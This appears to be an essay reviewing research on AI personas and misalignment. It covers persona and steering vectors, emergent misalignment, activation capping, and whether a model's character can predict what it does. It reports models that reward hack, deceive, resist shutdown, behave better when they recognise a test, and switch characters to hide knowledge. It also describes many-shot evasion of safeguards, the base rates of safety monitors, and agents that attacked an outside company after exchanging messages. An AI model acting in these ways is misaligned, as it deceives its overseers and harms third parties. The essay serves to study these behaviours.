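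A persona vector can reveal only a trait that someone has thought to test. Wang and colleagues looked for whatever had changed inside the misaligned copies of GPT-4o, without choosing a trait first. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active each had become after training on wrong answers, then steered the model with each of the top 1,000.

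Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was most active on passages where morally dubious characters speak, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies made them behave better.

Several of the other features concerned sarcasm, and their activity may help to distinguish a joking character from a malicious one, which the training rule alone can't do. Copies trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active "sarcasm in fiction" feature than copies trained on subtly wrong advice, and gave more satirical or absurd answers. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations to break the law but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a different sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. However, no copy behaved exactly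 as any one feature would suggest, and the sarcasm comparison used only one training run for each dataset.

The change in the toxic persona feature's activity separated every misaligned copy from every aligned one. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had chosen the feature partly because it became more active in some of the same copies. Two other results are more impressive. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though the misalignment score was still 0%.

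Developers could take the 5% result as a warning to check their data. It is a forecast of what more of the same training would do, because the model trained on 5% was behaving well by the only measure available.

Other researchers have since found similar features in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four such models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) answers the worry about choosing features after the fact by extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned model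 exists and comparing them with random ones.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues asked where the Assistant lies among the characters a model can play. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, under five versions of the instructions, and also as the default Assistant. They then averaged each model's activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average for the default Assistant minus the average across the roles.

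In all three models, this axis was close to the main dimension on which the roles differed. Consultants, reviewers and analysts were near the Assistant's end, and ghosts, bards and hermits were near the other. When Qwen was given the role of a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. After the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

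The axis can measure which character a situation brings out, which identity-based motivation theory has no way to do. Lu and colleagues tracked a model's position on the axis from one turn to the next. It stayed near the Assistant's end in conversations about coding and writing, and drifted away when users disclosed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. The meaning of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, equivalent to a correlation of at least 0.73.

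The link between position and behaviour was weaker. In the conversations with 275 roles, the model's position in the first turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the share of harmful requests it then complied with. Models playing angels were about as far from the Assistant as models playing demons, but they complied less often. Moving away from the Assistant's end made harmful replies possible but did not determine which character replaced the Assistant.

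For safety, it may be enough to keep a model from drifting. Lu and colleagues did this with "activation capping", which acts only when the projection on the axis falls below a chosen floor, τ:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here v has length 1. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v, raising the projection to 5. If the projection is 6, nothing changes. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts designed to change the model's character, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the settings using the same tests, so the results might be less favourable on new prompts.

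A floor set in one language may not suit another. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the direction of the axis varies between languages and is closer to the English direction in languages with more text on the web.

### Turning the Big Five up and down

In *From Representations to Behaviors* (July 2026), Zhang, Wang and Su applied feature steering to the personality traits that psychologists usually measure. They studied one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to the same situations, one high and one low in the trait, and looked for features that were active in the high reactions but not the low ones, or the reverse. They then checked which of these features changed the model's answers.

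To test the features they selected, they used a separate set of situations in which a user asks for advice and the model has to choose among several options. The table gives the share of choices that were high in the trait. The prompt assigned the model a personality in words. The last two columns convert the gap between high and low into a correlation with a single choice, using

$$r = \frac{p_{\text{high}} - p_{\text{low}}}{2\sqrt{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}}$$

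| Trait | No steering | Feature, high / low | Prompt, high / low | r, feature | r, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Extraversion | 0.45 | 0.66 / 0.40 | 0.57 / 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.44 / 0.10 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Openness | 0.52 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.62 / 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

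All five features moved the choices in the expected direction, though the shift for openness was tiny. The average correlation is 0.19 for the features and 0.18 for the prompt, both close to the bottom of Mischel's range, even though the researchers set the trait themselves. A stronger intervention could have produced a larger gap, so these figures aren't fixed properties of the model.

But strong steering can also damage the replies. Zhang and colleagues used a mean-difference vector, built much as persona vectors are, to raise the share of neurotic choices to 93%, but only 14% of the replies in that condition were usable. For extraversion and conscientiousness, steering in either direction lowered the trait.

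Zhang and colleagues then applied the same features to tests of social skill. More agreeableness improved anger management and ethical competence but made the model worse at some tasks that require self-assertion. More extraversion improved expressive skill and reduced attention to detail. They note that these patterns fit research on people. But with many skills and a large literature to compare them with, some matches would occur by chance. It would be more convincing to predict the direction of the effect on every skill in advance and count how many predictions were right.

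Wei and colleagues also compared their steering method with other methods. A language model rated how well Llama-3-8B-Instruct expressed each assigned trait, on a scale from 2 to 10. A simple prompt averaged 8.39, a more elaborate prompt 9.43, and a mean-difference vector 8.20. Their own method, which chose neurons to suit the topic, scored 9.59, and retraining the model scored 9.61. A good prompt therefore produced the assigned character almost as well as the best of the other methods. Access to the network is more useful for finding out what causes the behaviour than for producing it.

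### Why changing a feature tells us more than reading it

A feature that is very active in every misaligned model and in no aligned one might cause the misalignment, or it might be a by-product. Training on bad advice changes many things in a network at once, and any of them could correlate with misalignment without causing it. Studies that link conscientiousness to a longer life leave the same uncertainty about cause.

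Steering can distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers keep a model's weights and the user's question fixed and change only its activations along one direction. If adding the direction makes the answers malicious, and subtracting it from a misaligned model improves that model's behavior, the direction is at least part of a causal path. None of the studies of people described earlier comes this close to an intervention in Woodward's sense.

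However, a push in any direction can disturb a network, so researchers need a comparison. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tried random and shuffled vectors, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a similar check. If a random push of the same size doesn't make the model evil, the effect of v can't come merely from disturbing the network.

Steering can show that a direction affects the answers tested, but the direction's label could still be wrong. Researchers call a vector "sycophancy" because they made it with prompts about sycophancy, but it could represent something else, such as eagerness to finish the conversation. To find out whether it represents a trait, researchers have to test it in many situations that have little in common except the trait.

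### How much comes from a wide spread?

Correlations depend on how much the cases differ. Height predicts success at basketball much better in the general population than among professionals, who are nearly all tall. The models in a study usually vary as widely as the general population, or more widely, because researchers choose datasets and roles to make them differ.

We can calculate how much this matters. Suppose an outcome rises in a straight line with a trait, with the same random scatter at every level of the trait. Put both on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, so that the trait contributes r² to the variance of the outcome and the scatter contributes 1 − r². If researchers now study cases whose spread on the trait is u times as large, the trait's contribution becomes r²u² and the scatter stays the same. The new correlation is

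$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

When r is 0.30 and u is 5, r′ is about 0.84. The trait has exactly the same effect on the outcome as before.

Averaging adds to this effect. With the figures used earlier for people, a trait that correlates at 0.20 with a single act correlates at 0.47 with the average of 25 acts. If the trait then varies five times as much, the correlation rises to about 0.93. A study that trains models on datasets designed to make them evil, and averages each model's score over many replies, could report a correlation above 0.9 from a relation no stronger than the one Mischel complained about.

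The calculation also works in reverse. Lu and colleagues chose their 275 roles to cover a wide range of characters, and found correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. If those roles spread the model out twice as much as ordinary conversations do, the correlations in ordinary use would be 0.21 to 0.29. At five times the spread, they would be 0.08 to 0.12. These figures are rough because nobody has measured the ratio of spreads, u, for these roles, and because the scatter was uneven, with models near the Assistant's end hardly ever complying with harmful requests.

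The high correlation comes from a wide spread of datasets, so it describes the choice well when a developer has to pick between very different ones. But it will mislead someone screening a hundred ordinary, fairly harmless datasets for the one that makes a model slightly more sycophantic.

### From control to prediction

Researchers who can make a model sycophantic by adding the vector v to its activations know what it would do when they add v, but not what it will do in ordinary use. Nobody adds v then, and the model's behavior depends on the activations that a new situation produces. To read those activations, researchers have to run the model in that situation, and by then they can usually just read its reply.

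Reading a model's activations counts as prediction only when it happens before the act. Chan and two co-authors (2025) tested this over a short interval. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the researchers tried to predict from it whether the answer would be safe. A simple statistical readout of the activations did better than any text-based method they tested, including human readers and highly capable language models. A developer could use the readout to stop an unsafe answer, but it gives only seconds of warning and can't predict how the model will behave with next month's users.

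Forecasting a model's behaviour from its training data gives much more warning. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) gave machine learning researchers 64 datasets and asked them to choose which of eight behaviours each one would produce. The behaviours included resisting shutdown and answering as if from the nineteenth century. Many of the datasets were deliberately hard to predict. A choice counted as correct if training on the dataset had produced that behaviour at all, so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

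When asked whether a dataset made a model more likely to resist shutdown, the 21 researchers whose answers counted were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier language model, was right 86% of the time. Since 67% of the datasets had this effect, someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 67%, higher than the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol also picked the specific behaviour that a dataset was meant to produce in 57% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance, so it did use some information from the data.

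Any forecast based on persona vectors should beat both a baseline that always gives the same answer and a language model that predicts from reading the data. Ye and colleagues offer their full collection of 6,575 datasets for such tests. About 72% of the datasets had their intended effect on all five other models they trained, which gives a theory based only on the data some basis for prediction. Other datasets failed to reproduce their effect even when the researchers retrained the original model, which limits how accurate any forecast could be.

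A like-for-like comparison with the human figures would need models that nobody had deliberately made different from one another. Researchers could collect 300 versions of one model that companies had adapted for ordinary purposes, such as tutoring or customer service. In a sample that size, a correlation as small as about 0.11 would be statistically significant. The researchers would use neutral conversations to measure each version's projection on a direction for a trait such as honesty. They would then record a forecast for each version before running any further tests.

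The researchers would then put every version in a situation that doesn't mention honesty and that played no part in finding the direction. For example, a version might come across an error in its earlier work, halfway through a task, that the user hasn't noticed. The researchers could compare the correlation from one run of each version with Mischel's 0.20 to 0.30, and the correlation from averages over many situations with the 0.42 to 0.56 for people's behaviour over days and weeks. They would also report how widely the versions varied, so that others could adjust for it, and how far the forecast rates were from the true ones.

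Researchers could use the same versions to make simpler forecasts for comparison. They could ask each version what it would do in such a case, or count how often it had been honest in earlier conversations. The count would probably be hard to improve on, since people's past behaviour predicts their later behaviour better than questionnaires do.

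## Which limits remain even when a model can be copied, retrained and opened?

Researchers could run the study of 300 adapted models flawlessly and still draw the wrong conclusion. The direction they labelled "honesty" might represent something else, or the models might admit errors more often because they detect that they are being tested. Even a correct result might not hold for later models, or for rare lies that do serious damage. Researchers can study these problems more easily in models than in people, but they can't yet fully solve any of them.

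### Does a trait name pick out one thing inside a model?

Steering works only as well as the steering vector represents the trait. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on Llama 2 7B, an older open model, with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes. For each set, they built a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. On average, steering made the model favour the intended answer more strongly, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

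This can happen because a steering vector is an average over many questions and may not suit all of them. If the difference in activations between the two answers is (3, 0) for one question and (-2, 1) for another, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which points partly against the second. Braun and colleagues found that steering was most reliable for behaviours where the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. A developer can check this before steering to learn which trait names correspond to a consistent direction in the network.

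Even then, there may be no single direction in the model for a given behaviour. When Braun and colleagues kept the same questions but changed the style of prompt, they got steering vectors that worked about equally well but often pointed in different directions. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The choice of behaviour mattered more than the style of prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis, describes earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which behaviours that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in another.

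In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait "natural" if the model already showed it strongly, "steerable" if steering could bring it out, and "intractable" if their method couldn't produce it. Of 19 general traits, including sarcasm and the Big Five, 16 were steerable in Qwen but only 7 in gpt-oss. All nine task-related traits, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models, and steering raised them by an average of only 2 to 4 points out of 100.

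That is partly a ceiling effect, because a trait had to score at least 70 to count as natural. But it also means that we learn most from steering upwards about traits that depart from the Assistant's usual character, such as hyperbole and sycophancy, and least about that character itself. Researchers could learn more by turning the natural traits down, which Zeng and colleagues did not do systematically.

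Researchers steered Qwen with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of general traits. In 40 pairs, both traits came out much weaker than when each was steered alone. This shouldn't happen if each vector only strengthens its own trait, though steering strongly with two vectors at once may have damaged the replies.

The side effects of a vector can also be larger than its intended effect. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that encouraged hallucination (making things up) while applying preventative steering with a hallucination vector. At the strongest setting, Qwen2.5-7B still had a hallucination score of 77%, but the share of harmful requests that got past its safeguards had dropped from 72% to 4%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed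 the side effect.

In this case the side effect was welcome. With a sycophancy vector, however, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 8% to 12%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller changes may be noise. They suggest that the hallucination data weakened the models' refusals and that the vector partly prevented this. If so, the vector represented more of what the data taught than just the trait it is named for.

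*Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports another mismatch between labels and effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the conscientiousness vector pointed away from refusal more than any other Big Five vector, and only the neuroticism vector pointed towards it. The paper offers this geometry as an explanation for that model only.

Better tools may solve part of the problem. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to be more nervous also changed how careless it was, but this side effect was only 18% as large as the main effect and was in the direction implied by the similarity of the two vectors. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that changing only a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) controlled humour while keeping the text coherent. Still, when a prediction based on a persona vector fails, either the account of the character or the vector may be wrong. Meehl made a similar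 point about the side assumptions in psychologists' tests of their theories.

### Can models tell when researchers are testing them?

People often behave better when they know someone is watching. Srigley and colleagues (2014) studied a hospital with electronic counters on its hand-hygiene dispensers. Staff used the dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. An auditor relying only on her own observations would have badly overestimated how often staff cleaned their hands.

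Language models can often recognise a test too. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave several models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. For a random pair with one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test transcript the higher rating about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people. Later models may well do better. The same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit. It could have recognised tests more often than that, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

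Some of these signs are hard to remove. Researchers often save time by writing the Assistant's earlier replies themselves and letting the model continue from there. But according to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), post-trained models, unlike models fresh from pre-training, can recognise when they are generating text themselves. A model may therefore be able to tell that it didn't write the replies attributed to it.

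To see how much this could matter, suppose, with invented numbers, that a model lies in 5% of the situations it treats as real and 0.5% of those it treats as tests. It recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of ordinary conversations for tests. The rates of lying are then

$$\text{in tests: } 0.8 \times 0.5\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 1.4\%$$

$$\text{in ordinary use: } 0.1 \times 0.5\% + 0.9 \times 5\% = 4.55\%$$

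The tests make the model look more than three times as honest as it is, and running more of them would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

A persona account could treat this difference as part of the character. An assistant that behaves well only when it suspects a test has an if-then signature, and so does a nurse who washes her hands only in front of an auditor. But to measure the signature, researchers need to observe the assistant both when it suspects a test and when it doesn't, and tests mostly provide the first kind of observation.

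Researchers can try to remove a model's awareness that it is being tested, which psychologists usually can't do with a participant who has already guessed. Hua and colleagues tried this on the model they had trained to add type hints only during evaluation. A steering vector made it behave as if in ordinary use even when the prompt contained signs of a test. This is encouraging, but they had created the habit themselves, so they knew what to look for. The method also depends on the vector representing test awareness and little else, which is the problem discussed above.

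Developers can also compare test results with records of ordinary use. This works for common behaviour such as flattery, but less well for acts that are rare or that a developer must prevent.

### Is there anything besides the personas?

Even with a perfect description of the Assistant and tests that the model couldn't recognise, researchers might fail to predict the model's behaviour if something other than the character affects what it writes.

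Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether the network has aims of its own. At one end is the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the network has its own aims, perhaps very strange ones, and plays the Assistant only as long as this serves them. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation. It has no aims, and any goals in its output belong to the characters.

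They place a "router" between these. It is a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep users talking. The model might learn to switch to a new character whenever the user seems bored. No character would have the goal of holding the user's attention, but the system as a whole would behave as if it had that goal.

A router could also deceive people without any character telling a lie. In the paper's example, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. If a developer trains the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, the model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who really doesn't know. A lie detector built from the activations of lying characters might catch Alice's lie but miss the switch to Bob.

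Some evidence suggests that post-training affects more than what the model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says that the Assistant will work out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice if a coin lands heads, and write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result, so the model has to predict what the user will write next. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the experiment, which also varied which task went with heads, the model generally favoured the outcome that the Assistant would prefer. Before post-training, the same network usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

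A pure predictor of text should treat a fair coin as fair, so this counts against the strictest version of the operating-system view. But it doesn't show that the network has its own aims. The Assistant's traits may have carried over to other people the model portrays, or the model may have learned to continue stories in ways that suit the Assistant. Marks and colleagues doubt that such observations do much to decide between the views.

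Post-trained models also contain some features that their pre-trained versions lack. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, these were less than 1% of the features examined. They often concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's feelings. Some may only add detail to the Assistant. However, Marks and colleagues point out that features left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret. If so, researchers using current methods would be more likely to find evidence for the persona account than evidence against it.

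Other studies find behaviour that an assigned character doesn't explain. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compared characters that had the same model and tools and differed only in their written descriptions. They gave the same core advice but varied in tone and in what they added. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites a study in which the story around a task explained several times more of the variation in behaviour than the assigned persona did. Like the earlier experiments with persona prompts, these studies are less of a problem for the persona selection model, because the shared core may come from the Assistant's own character.

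*Many Are My Names* (2026) reports a set of internal features for "immersive simulation", which distinguish the detached way a model writes as the Assistant from the way it writes when absorbed in a role. The absorbed mode sometimes switches on when a user expresses strong emotion, and the Assistant then becomes bizarre and theatrical. Knowing what activates this mode would help predict such behavior more than knowing how theatrical the Assistant is on average.

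Marks and colleagues expect much larger amounts of post-training to give models more opportunity to develop aims that belong to no persona. Their impression, which is not based on measurement, is that the account did not become less useful in 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training. In *persona selection model*, a shorter statement for general readers, Anthropic says it is confident that personas are an important part of how assistants behave today, but less confident that they are the whole explanation or will remain a good one.

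*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an outside critic's essay about artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), gives a more specific reason for doubt. It considers models that reason at length before they answer. In a simple form of this reasoning, the model proposes an answer, writes "wait", proposes a different one, and finally chooses the best. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever reasoning gets good results, and this procedure has little to do with character. The essay accepts that character could still affect the reasoning in two ways. If a baby is in the way of a robot making coffee, a robot with a kind character may never think of kicking the baby aside, or may think of it and reject the idea.

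The essay also argues that a model trained to superhuman ability would have no example of a kind superintelligence to imitate, so its values could develop in ways people would not endorse. One commenter replied that the model's motives would mostly carry over, since training would change it gradually. Another pointed out that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no example to follow either. Neither reply shows that the values would survive, and no experiment on today's models can settle the question. Researchers can already test part of the argument by saving copies of a model throughout reinforcement learning and checking whether the same description of its character predicts the behavior of later copies as accurately as that of earlier ones.

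### A subject that changes while people study it

Developers replace language models every few months, and the new ones can behave quite differently, whereas psychologists can usually assume that people next year will be much like people this year. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in the same conversation, self-reports correlated with behaviour at 0.75 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and at -0.53 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released the two models less than a year apart, but they also differ in size, so we can't attribute the whole difference to newer training. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's self-reports would have misled anyone who had learned to trust Claude Haiku 4.5's.

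Some relationships carry over better from one model to another. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a line to four models, and it predicted a fifth fairly well, especially for sycophancy. A theory can still apply to new models if it describes how training shapes behaviour and allows researchers to measure the details again for each model. A list of one model's traits goes out of date when the developer retires that model.

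Theories about models can also change the models. The philosopher Ian Hacking described a similar process in people, which he called a looping effect. People who learn how experts classify them may change how they act or see themselves, so the experts have to revise the classification. One of his examples is multiple personality. When the diagnosis began to spread in the 1970s, patients typically had two or three personalities. Within about a decade the average was 17, and therapists had come to expect and look for many personalities.

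In language models, the loop runs through training data. People write about how AI assistants behave, developers train new models on that writing, and the models draw on it when they play the Assistant. A pre-training experiment by Tice and colleagues showed that text about AI can have this effect. Text on other subjects can also shape the Assistant. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on third-person stories about human characters, and the characters' traits could pass to the Assistant. In one case, the model learned from the stories that helpful, friendly characters talk about crows in response to a trigger.

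Publishing a theory of AI character could change whether it is true of later models. If many articles report that assistants become deceptive under pressure, a model trained on those articles may learn that assistants behave this way. Developers could also read the articles and train against the deception, which could make the theory false. Published tests have a related problem, since a model trained on descriptions of a test may recognise it.

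The loop is easier to study in models than in people, because a released model's weights stay fixed until someone trains it again, while a patient can read about her diagnosis at any time. Researchers can also train one copy of a model with the writing about AI and another without it. The main obstacle is the cost of pre-training large models, so researchers run these comparisons on small ones, and the largest models may respond differently.

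Developers can also use the loop on purpose. Marks and colleagues see Claude's constitution partly as an attempt to create a new kind of character for models to learn from. If this works, the constitution will predict Claude's behaviour well, because Anthropic trained Claude to fit it. That would be a success for the training method, but only weak evidence that anyone could predict the character of a model trained another way.

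### Average traits and rare acts

Aggregation averages out unusual occasions, but those occasions often matter most for safety. An assistant that behaves well in 9,999 runs out of 10,000 has an excellent average, but in a million runs it will do something harmful about 100 times.

Suppose a developer uses a monitor that catches 99% of harmful runs and gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs, we should expect roughly these results:

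| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct. The monitor is very accurate by the usual standards, but harmless runs are so much more common than harmful ones that false alarms far outnumber real ones.

The monitor is still useful, because it cuts the number of runs that need review from a million to about 10,000. If a second monitor were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about half of the runs flagged by both would be harmful. Two monitors built on similar models would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. A monitor that flags a run only after the harmful act may also be too late to prevent it.

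Testing before release can miss rare acts. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 runs on average, there is a 37% chance that none of 10,000 test runs will show it. A developer would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the act at least once, assuming that the model didn't recognise the tests and that they resembled ordinary use.

A measure of character could help here by showing which models are more likely to do harm. Suppose a model's hostility varies from run to run along a bell curve, and the model does something harmful only when its hostility is more than 3.72 standard deviations above average, which happens about once in 10,000 runs. If training raises the average by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to about 6 in 10,000. That change would be too small to notice in most conversations, so a persona vector that detected it would give a valuable warning.

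The rate also depends on the spread. If the average stays the same while the spread grows by 20%, the rate rises to nearly 10 in 10,000. Two models with the same average hostility could therefore differ tenfold in how often they do harm. The calculation also assumes that the bell curve holds far from the average, where researchers have the least data. Rare acts may instead come from unusual situations, which a measure taken in ordinary conversations would miss.

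Copies of a model can also get into such a situation together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, after agents that were supposed to be isolated had begun exchanging messages. The group and the task therefore mattered as well as the character of any one agent.

A persona account that described the Assistant as law-abiding would have led to the wrong prediction. An account of it as determined to finish its tasks might have suggested that some agents would overstep their limits, but not when, or how many would join in.

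This is difficult partly because groups can magnify small differences. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once enough others are rioting. The first person needs no others, the second needs one, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. Each person who joins sets off the next, until all 100 are rioting. If the second person needs two others instead of one, only the first person riots, even though the crowd's average willingness to riot is almost the same. We don't know whether the agents influenced one another in this way, but even a very good measure of their average character might not have revealed the danger.

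The persona selection model does apply to the messages. Showing a model many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can get round its safeguards, which Marks and colleagues attribute to the examples giving the model overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with everything. By the same reasoning, messages from agents that had already joined an attack should make other agents more likely to join. Someone could have predicted this beforehand, but the prediction gives only the direction of the effect, not its size, and doesn't explain why the first agent began.

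Researchers could test it in a simulation with no connection to real systems. They would run the same agents on the same task many times, with and without messages between them, and with and without a benefit from attacking an outside target. Before each set of runs, they would write down how many agents they expected to join.
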